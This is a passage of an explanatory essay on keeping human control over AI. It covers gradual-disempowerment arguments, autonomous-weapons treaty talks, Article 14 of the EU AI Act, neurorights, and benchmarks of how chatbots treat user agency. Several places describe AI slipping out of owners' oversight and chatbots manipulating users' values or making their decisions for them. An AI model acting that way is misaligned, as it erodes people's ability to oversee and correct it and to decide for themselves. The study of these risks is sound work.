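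Competition explains why people might let this happen. Suppose a shipping company spends 5% of its budget on staff who check its software's decisions. A rival drops the checks and cuts its prices by 4%. The first company may have to do the same to keep its customers, even if both owners would prefer to have the checks. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. And if young people expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, so employers later find fewer people able to do the work.

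### Whether influence comes from being needed

Some history supports the second step. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. They also point to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

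However, being needed does not guarantee influence. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. Labour gives people power only if they can withhold it. People can also have influence without labour to withhold. Pensioners keep their votes and legal rights after they stop working, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers and share courts and political parties with them, so a state that took away pensioners' votes would anger their working children too. This reply is fair, but it also means that the argument hasn't been tested on a real case, because no known democracy has had almost everyone in the pensioners' position. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that the influence people get from being needed is hard to recognise because it has never been absent.

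### Why earlier automation may be a poor guide

Machines have replaced human labour for more than two centuries, during which workers in industrial countries became richer and won the vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this pattern may not hold for AI. They say earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could also take over any new jobs people might otherwise move into.

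This reply depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly all work. If AI stalls at half of all tasks, the older pattern may continue. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Rising wages are therefore compatible with both views, which makes the argument hard to refute early on.

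### Ownership, votes and law

People can have an income without working if they own shares or receive payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy. If their spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, their share would fall to 14%. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

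Much depends on who directs the other 86%. If human shareholders do, the dockers have lost power to other people rather than to machines. Humanity as a whole would lose power only if the shareholders also lost control, perhaps because their AI systems worked too fast for anyone to oversee and owners who intervened would lose business to competitors. That is possible, but it does not follow from job losses alone.

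A government that relies on taxing its citizens' work loses money if they stop working, whereas one that taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income can threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would protect people's incomes only by making them more dependent on the state. This concern applies more to a monthly benefit that ministers can cut than to shares that citizens own outright, though someone must still enforce that ownership.

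Votes and legal rights also depend on people being willing to enforce them. A court can order a government to pay a woman who has never had a job, so her right does not depend on her own labour, but officials have to carry out the order. If the government defies the court, soldiers and police have to decide whom to support. They have often obeyed terrible orders, but they can refuse, and rulers know it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this check by taking over surveillance, policing and fighting.

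This suggests that some jobs matter far more than others. A country that automated every port could still have officials who refuse unlawful orders, but one that automated its police could lose that check even if nearly everyone stayed in work. The argument is more convincing about the people who carry out a state's orders than about labour in general.

### Whether assistants would strengthen citizens

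AI could also give citizens abilities that only organisations used to have, and people who cannot afford a lawyer would gain the most. For example, if a council plans to close a library, an assistant could read the 400-page budget, find the relevant line, and help residents write an objection and contact their neighbours.

But the council would have assistants too. If it received 20,000 well-argued objections in a week, it would probably have software summarise them. A long letter would also no longer show that somebody cared enough to write it. Kulveit and colleagues add that laws drafted with AI might become too complex for citizens to deal with unaided. Residents would then need an assistant just to have as much say as before.

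Assistants can help people use the power they have, especially their votes, but they cannot restore the dockers' ability to close the port. So they are a good answer to the worry that citizens will be confused or disorganised, but not to the worry that governments will no longer need their citizens.

### Whether the losses would spread and last

One objection to the fifth step is that institutions check one another. States regulate companies, for instance, and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these connections can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. But governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in many public places, so the case also shows that correction is possible. Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that AI makes such corrections harder.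 Their reason for thinking so is that companies, states and individuals would all have an incentive to hand more over to AI at the same time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could itself interrupt that progress, because unemployed people, as long as they still vote, could elect a government that restricts AI.

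A claim that people will lose influence permanently needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower anyone permanently. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Evidence for one step of a pathway to disempowerment also does not establish the next. A city that lets software run its buses has given up very little if it can cancel the contract. Cancelling would be much harder if the city had sold the depots and dismissed everyone who knew how to run the buses, but even that loss would be local and reversible.

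Given these criticisms, the argument is best read as a warning about what could happen under certain conditions. Its early steps have some historical support, but the later ones, from people losing leverage to permanently losing influence, are mostly conjecture.

### Control as what people can still do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control in terms of what people can no longer do, whereas the term usually means that people can no longer restrain an AI system. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, whose outcome is not already certain, and reliably achieve them. Power over things is not enough for this, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

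On their account, control has four requirements. Suppose the residents of a town want clean drinking water.

- *Setting goals*: the residents must be able to agree on what they want and change their minds later.
- *A working control loop*: they must be able to find out whether the water is clean, decide what to do and act on it.
- *Requisite variety*: they need enough engineers, money and time to deal with whatever gets in the way, such as a flood.
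- *Aligned goals*: the people and departments involved must not work against one another.

AI could undermine any of these. Fake comments could swamp a public consultation and keep the residents from agreeing, or the treatment plant's software could become too complex for anyone to notice a fault. AI does not take control of the water in either case. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without AI gaining it, and that this does not require superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

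They also hold that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goal. The mayor may be in control when the residents are not, and the residents may have no say over when the pumps run but still decide how clean the water must be. Distinguishing levels helps separate harmless delegation from the kind that matters, because people can give up a lower-level goal and keep a higher one. Distinguishing individuals from groups explains the port, where each docker can still achieve his private goals but the dockers as a group can no longer achieve theirs.

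The definition is very broad, since a drought or a recession can also stop a town from achieving its goals. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses were possible long before advanced AI. The definition helps identify what people have lost, but not how likely they are to lose it. It can also be hard to apply to people who are content, because residents who like everything their government does will seem to be in control until they want something it refuses.

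### How experts rated the loss of human agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered harm over the next five years. One of the risks, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", included people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 127 said they had expertise in this one.

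Experts did not rate loss of agency among the five most severe risks in a scenario where organisations and governments carried on as usual. The fifth risk scored 3.44 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so loss of agency scored 3.44 or lower. In a second scenario, with pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Only five risks exceeded 10%, and loss of agency was not one of them, so its chance was between 5% and 10%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

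They were more worried about power centralization, in which AI concentrates power and wealth among those who control it. They rated its severity at 3.47 and put its chance of catastrophe at 18%, falling to 11% with the measures.

These numbers summarise opinions, not measured frequencies. Many of the experts may have volunteered because they were already worried, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But they also suggest that the severity scale may suit sudden harms better than gradual social change. One expert who chose loss of agency as a top concern thought the best chances of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within the five years, even if the outcomes themselves came later, so a five-year rating would miss most of that concern.

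The categories also split gradual disempowerment between two risks. Loss of agency includes both a person letting a chatbot make her decisions and a society losing the ability to control its own direction, while power centralization covers people losing power to other people. Neither rating measures how likely the experts considered Kulveit and colleagues' full scenario.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies. Four companies acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk and none acknowledged power centralization, whereas 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI. Companies may recognise risks without publishing them, so these counts are better evidence of what companies are willing to discuss than of what they know.

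### What the current figures measure

US companies are adopting AI quickly. Saeri and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures showing that 33% of companies with at least 250 employees used it in January 2026 and 42% by August, compared with 22% of all US businesses. These figures don't measure how much decision-making companies hand over to AI. A company that uses AI to tidy up its emails is counted the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers, although it has given up much less control.

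The figures also do not measure political influence. Figures on jobs would not measure it either, because people who cannot find work still have a vote, and a government may ignore people with secure jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. Researchers could use these to learn more about who runs companies, but not whether citizens can change what their government does. For that, they would have to check whether policy still changes when public opinion does. Even then, the results could be misleading if AI had helped to shape public opinion.

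## What law requires for human control and for the brain

While people still have influence over their governments, they can use it to make human control a legal requirement. Diplomats have tried to do this for autonomous weapons, the European Union has done it for some civilian AI, and a few governments have begun to protect the brain. These efforts protect different people, and the consequences for breaking the rules differ even more.

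### The search for a weapons rule

In April 2013 Article 36, the campaign group behind the phrase "meaningful human control", published a paper on British policy. The British government had said its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 objected that this could mean almost anything, and asked for meaningful human control over each attack. Later that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the subject.

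The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are still discussing autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Most countries at its 2021 Review Conference wanted to negotiate new rules, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reported that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts the more modest task of agreeing on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report in September 2026.

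The report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that only this capability matters, according to a United Nations transcript. A government therefore cannot exempt a weapon by saying its designers intended it for another purpose.

Delegates argued most about the human role. Earlier drafts called for "human judgment and control", whereas the adopted text calls for "control and human judgment", so that "human" describes only "judgment". In the debate reported in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel said the older phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates, and Britain said that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that lawful use may require. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional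 Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by contrast, had asked states to attach "human" to both words.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a binding treaty, did not ask for constant control either. It told the group that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. Singapore supported this view on practical grounds, saying that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. The adopted text lets humans exercise control directly or indirectly. This is closer to the view of Wood, who thinks people can control a weapon by limiting it beforehand, than to that of campaigners who want a human decision on every attack.

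If control can be indirect, a great deal depends on the limits people set in advance, and here the text lost some of its detail. The draft that Human Rights Watch praised on 1 September listed several:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon.
- Operators restrict its targets, area, duration, scale and number of attacks.
- Only a human can change its targets or mission.
- Somebody can deactivate it.

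The adopted report still contains measures to support control. Delegates discussed it a week later at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, among other points, still needed work. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

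Human Rights Watch lists further cuts and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on them. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Some of these cuts matter for the tracing condition, because a commander cannot fairly answer for a weapon that nobody in her position could understand. However, in den Bosch says the report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. If so, part of the idea remains without the more technical terms.

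None of this is legally binding yet. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that its references to control and human judgment do not create a new legal standard.

### Two more years of talks

The next Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiations on a rule book. The conference instead agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, Anews reports.

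Support for a treaty is wider than the outcome suggests. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations, and at the conference the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty.

Supporters say that armies are already testing and deploying these weapons, and that rules will be harder to agree on once the weapons are routine. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups argued this before the conference. Austria also worries that without common rules, each country will interpret the law of war differently. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that a machine can tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. The law already forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, so her doubt is about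 whether such weapons can comply with existing rules.

Opponents answer that the existing rules are enough. Russia told the delegates that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. The United States takes a similar position. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States also argues that fixed standards would hold back its forces against enemies who ignore them.

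The Americans have a point about variety, since a system that shoots down drones at sea needs different supervision from a munition that circles over a city. But a standard that each army applies to itself can become very weak under pressure. The Lieber Institute's article, which is fairly sympathetic to the US position, describes Israeli operators in Gaza who often spent only about twenty seconds on each target suggested by the Lavender system. An army could call that appropriate judgment, and another country would have no agreed rule for disputing it.

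Campaigners could try to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Countries frustrated by the CCW did this to ban anti-personnel landmines, and the United States never joined that treaty but did reduce its stockpiles, according to WGCU. South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty but warned against moving the talks, because the CCW includes the countries that build the weapons. A treaty without those countries could still stigmatize the weapons, but it would not bind them legally.

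### Control case by case

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini offer a way between a single standard and none in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They agree that different weapons and settings call for different amounts of control. But in every case, they argue, the human has to fill three roles:

- As a *fail-safe actor*, she helps prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack.
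- As an *accountability attractor*, she is in a position where a court could fairly hold her responsible.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, she ensures that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

Since nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the strictest levels of human control by default. States could use a lower level only for exceptions listed in an international agreement. Missile defence is an obvious candidate because it has to react at once and mostly destroys objects rather than people.

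Under US policy, a commander or official judges how much control is appropriate, whereas under the default rule a government that wanted less control would first have to persuade other governments. That rule would also restrict Wood's anti-tank weapon, which picks its own targets on farmland at night, unless states had agreed on an exception for weapons like it.

The proposal's weakness is political, because the countries that refused to negotiate in November would have to accept strict control as the default and ask permission to depart from it. They might accept a treaty that listed the exceptions from the start, but its quality would then depend on how long the list was.

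### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal statement of what human oversight of civilian AI involves, but it will not fill this gap because it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, border control, public benefits and credit scores. It would cover the software that refused Ana her €10,000 loan, but not the software used by the clerk who has two seconds for each payment, because the act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its rules on credit scoring.

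The first paragraph requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer), or both.

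The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". At Ana's bank, this could mean the following:

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Notice that refusals doubled overnight |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Remember that he usually agrees with the score |
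| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that "15%" describes applicants like Ana |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve the loan despite the score |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt | Stop the scoring until engineers find the fault |

The fifth paragraph concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings could get someone arrested or deported, so the exception removes much of the protection where people need it most.

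Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

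### Whether Article 14 secures control

Article 14 mostly secures the means of control. Its fourth paragraph concerns what the overseer is *able* to do, but a bank officer can have an override button and never press it. Article 26 helps by requiring the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum share of errors that may get through. An officer given 200 refusals to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

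Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias rather than to prevent it. The bias also depends on the workplace, which the provider does not run. Training did not prevent the bias in experiments, so an officer could know that he tends to agree with the software and still go on agreeing with it.

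The article can also be read more strictly, because its first paragraph requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively* and its second gives oversight a purpose. A regulator could conclude that a system fails if trained reviewers miss most of its errors in a realistic test, even if it has every control on the list. The technical standards that will spell out the article could include such tests. No court has yet had to choose between the readings, because the duties have not started.

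Even on the stricter reading, Article 14 gives Ana no right to have a person review her case. It sets duties for the companies, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person concerned. The AI Act does let her complain to the national authority that supervises the market, and it entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The authority can fine a company that breaks the main rules on high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a fine would not get Ana her loan.

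### Cognitive liberty and the proposed neurorights

People who want to protect the brain often begin with cognitive liberty, a term that Wrye Sententia and other campaigners promoted in the early 2000s. It means a person's freedom to decide what happens in her own mind, including the freedom to refuse a technology that would alter it and the freedom to use one. A worker whose employer wants her to wear a headset that measures attention would rely on the freedom to refuse. Rita Leggett, who lost her seizure-warning implant when its maker ran out of money, might have relied on the freedom to use it, although that freedom does not oblige anyone to maintain the device.

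In *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights:

- *Cognitive liberty* protects people from coerced use of neurotechnology.
- *Mental privacy* protects information about their brains from access without consent.
- *Mental integrity* protects them from harmful interference with their brain activity.
- *Psychological continuity* protects their sense of identity from changes they did not agree to.

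The Neurorights Foundation, which the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste helped set up, has a different list. It also includes mental privacy and personal identity, but adds free will, fair access to mental enhancement and protection from biased algorithms. Mental privacy is the easiest to turn into law because it resembles existing privacy rules. A right to free will is much harder because a judge would have to decide when a brain device had violated it.

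### Chile, UNESCO and the American states

Chile went furthest, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and that the law especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment is in force, but a companion bill with detailed rules, which the Senate passed the same year, had not become law by 2025.

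In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought one. He complained that Emotiv stored his brain data and would not let him export it without a paid licence. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the data. The court held that Emotiv needed specific consent to use the recordings for research, so agreeing to general terms was not enough. It ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

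UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to treat neural data as sensitive and to protect other data that could be used to infer a person's mental state. It advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. It applies to all UNESCO members but is not legally binding, so it matters mainly as a model for national laws.

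In the United States at least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws, with different definitions:

| State | In force since | What the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Neural data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system |
| Montana | October 2025 | Data captured by neurotechnology, added to a law on genetic privacy |
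| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only |

Because the states define neural data differently, a wristband that reads the nerve signals going to the hand could fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. A headset company in Colorado could argue that the state's law doesn't cover it because it measures customers' attention without using the data to identify them. California excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so this part of its law doesn't cover a company that guesses someone's mood from her eye movements. California lets people limit some uses of their neural data, while Colorado and Connecticut generally require consent first.

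Legislators wrote these laws with consumer products in mind, and the laws largely exempt medical records and clinical trial data, which have their own rules. Recordings from Brad Smith's implant may therefore have less protection under these laws than recordings from a meditation headband.

### Whether existing rights are enough

In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Jan Christoph Bublitz accepts that neurotechnology raises real human-rights concerns but argues that the campaign for new rights is a mistake, because the proposed rights are poorly defined and not grounded enough in existing scholarship. Human-rights treaties already protect privacy and freedom of thought, and the right to hold thoughts is absolute, so a government cannot restrict it even in an emergency. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also explicitly protects mental integrity. Adding rights each time a technology appears could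 make all rights seem less important. It could also imply that existing rights do not cover the mind, which would help a company accused of violating them.

Bublitz also objects to treating the brain as special. If an advertiser learns that a woman is depressed, she has much the same complaint whether the information came from a headset or her search history.

Defenders of neurorights reply that courts have rarely had to apply freedom of thought, so nobody knows whether it covers brain recordings on a company's server. They argue that users should not have to wait years for a judgment. The Neurorights Foundation's *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024) examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. This is evidence that companies are not restraining themselves, but it is weaker evidence that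 new human rights are needed, because an ordinary privacy statute could impose those limits.

The Emotiv ruling fits both views. The court cited the new constitutional wording, but it also relied on the ordinary right to privacy and on Chile's rules about consent to research. Girardi might have won without the amendment. But if the constitution had not mentioned the brain, he might not have sued, and the court might not have sent the device to the health authority.

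Bublitz seems right that most of these problems do not require a new human right. But his argument does not count against specific laws that apply existing rights to new devices. A statute requiring headset makers to obtain separate consent for research would give users much of what Girardi won, without each having to go to court.

### Who can enforce the rules

| | Autonomous weapons | Article 14 | Brain and neural data |
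|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Mainly civilians, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | People affected by high-risk systems in the EU | Users of neurotechnology, mostly as consumers |
| What it requires | Control and human judgment, in a text that is not binding | Systems that people can oversee, and competent overseers | Consent or limits on data use; in Chile, also respect for mental integrity |
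| Who can enforce it | Nobody under the 2026 text; courts can still punish war crimes | National authorities, which can impose fines | In Chile, individuals through the courts; in the US states, mainly public officials |

The person most affected usually has the least power to enforce the rule. A villager whose house was destroyed by an autonomous weapon could not invoke the expert group's report. She would have to persuade a state or an international court to act under the existing law of war. The United States has imposed sanctions on one such court, the International Criminal Court. Ana can complain to an authority but cannot make it pursue the bank. Girardi, however, could go to court himself, and he got an order that dealt with his own data.

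His case was also much easier, because a court can tell whether a company has deleted a file. It is harder to tell whether an officer had enough time to judge a target, or whether a reviewer thought about Ana's application before he agreed with the score. Data laws are easier to enforce partly because they require less.

The American laws also protect information about the brain more than the actions a person takes through it. If the company behind the speech device that turned a patient's attempted "no" into "yes" kept her recordings private and used them only as she had agreed, it could comply with all of them while the hospital went ahead with a treatment she had tried to refuse. She would have to rely on the older law on medical consent and faulty products, and she would first have to report the device's mistake through the device itself.

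## What protecting human standing could require in practice

Laws often provide one kind of protection without the others, as the data laws do for the patient whose "no" came out as "yes". Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, makes the related point that most policy proposals on weapons rely on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment, but people can exert control in various ways that workable rules have to distinguish.

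"Protecting human standing" is at least as vague. Whether standing means moral status, the authority to make claims or equal civic rank, people who want to protect it could demand any of five things:

| Demand | Observable test | Main cost | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | Reviewers reverse most of the machine's errors and few of its correct decisions | Delay, and new errors where people judge worse than the machine | People who would be safer with the machine's decision |
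| People keep the capacities to decide | They still perform adequately when the machine is off | Time for practice | Employers, and people who would rather learn something else |
| People can contest decisions and get reasons | People with a justified complaint get a correction while it can still help them | Staff time and slower service | Organisations with many cases, and those who think explanations rarely reveal errors |
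| People keep collective power to change or withdraw systems | Objections have led to changes, and the organisation can work without the system | Keeping an alternative ready | Manufacturers, and experts who do not want safety put to a vote |
| Humans keep a rank above machines | No rule lets a machine's interests outweigh a person's comparable interests | Injustice to machines, if any have interests | People who base moral status on capacities rather than species |

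An organisation can meet some of these demands on paper without protecting anyone, so the tests concern results. Giving a human the final say, for instance, helps in some workplaces but not in others. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Green, however, cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

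The right to contest a decision also requires an organisation that is accountable for it. Li and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

The demand that humans rank above machines is separate from the others and disputed. Someone who bases moral status on the capacity to suffer or to reason will say that a machine with that capacity would have the same claims as a person. Someone who thinks machines can never have interests will find the demand empty. Supporters of the demand could borrow Waldron's idea that people hold their rank by birth rather than merit, but this explains only why humans are equal to one another and leaves open why machines must rank below them. The other four demands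 do not depend on settling this dispute. For example, Ana, whose bank refused her a loan, would deserve reasons whatever the moral status of the bank's software.

### Testing how chatbots treat their users

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how far 25 language models support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. For each of six behaviours, they had a language model play a user and write 500 prompts. Another model scored each reply from 10 down to 0, deducting points for each listed fault.

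One simulated student asked why a statistical measure fell as she added variables, and wanted guidance without a direct explanation. A chatbot that asked her guiding questions and suggested an experiment kept all 10 points. Another explained the answer and scored zero after 18 points in deductions.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
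| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

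Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored worst on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

These scores depend on contestable views about what agency requires. An experienced user, for example, may prefer a quick answer based on a guess to a clarifying question. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the scoring model's ratings agreed moderately with their average (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual raters agreed much less with the average of the others (0.32). Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and discourage developers from trying to maximise the score.

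The benchmark also scores only a single reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in conversations of up to six turns. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%. For learning and skills, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation about two job offers, the chatbot began with a recommendation instead of helping the user compare them.

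The figures are low partly because the test was hard. The simulated users had instructions to persist and change tactics if the chatbot deflected them, and expert reviewers thought 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the replies, although both were also among the models tested. However, outside experts agreed with Luna's judgments in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

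Both benchmarks measure only what chatbots write, so they can detect that a chatbot gave away the answer but not whether a student learned less as a result. They also do not test whether anyone can contest a decision or withdraw a system.

### Measuring how much involvement people want

The Human Agency Scale describes how a person and an AI agent divide work. At H1 the agent handles a task alone, at H3 the two are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rate a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs. They also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task needed.

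Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks and less on about a quarter. The two groups agreed on the other 26.9%. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 occupations. Still, workers were positive about having AI do 46.1% of the tasks completely, and most of those who favoured this wanted to free up time for more valuable work.

The survey's wording makes the main comparison harder to interpret. The survey asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the levels workers want. A worker might choose H4 because she enjoys the task or because she expects the AI to make mistakes. Among workers who voiced concerns about AI, the most common concern was distrust of its accuracy and reliability. If that distrust explains many of the answers, workers may want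 less involvement as AI improves from its level in early 2025, when the survey was done.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, later applied the scale to actual use by having a language model classify about 245,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. People led the work in 72% of them, and the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%. But the sample left out Anthropic's agents, such as Claude Code, which people use to delegate longer tasks, and the researchers checked the classifier by hand on only ten conversations for each measure.

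Among the same conversations, people substantially reworked Claude's output in 46% of those about trivial matters and 60% of those about consequential ones, but only 52% of those with the highest stakes. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken when the stakes are highest. However, people asked for explanations more often in these cases, which may be the right response to legal or financial advice that they cannot rewrite themselves.

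Preferences also vary outside work. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about imagined uses of AI agents. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of physical or mental health. When answering in their own words, they often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say.

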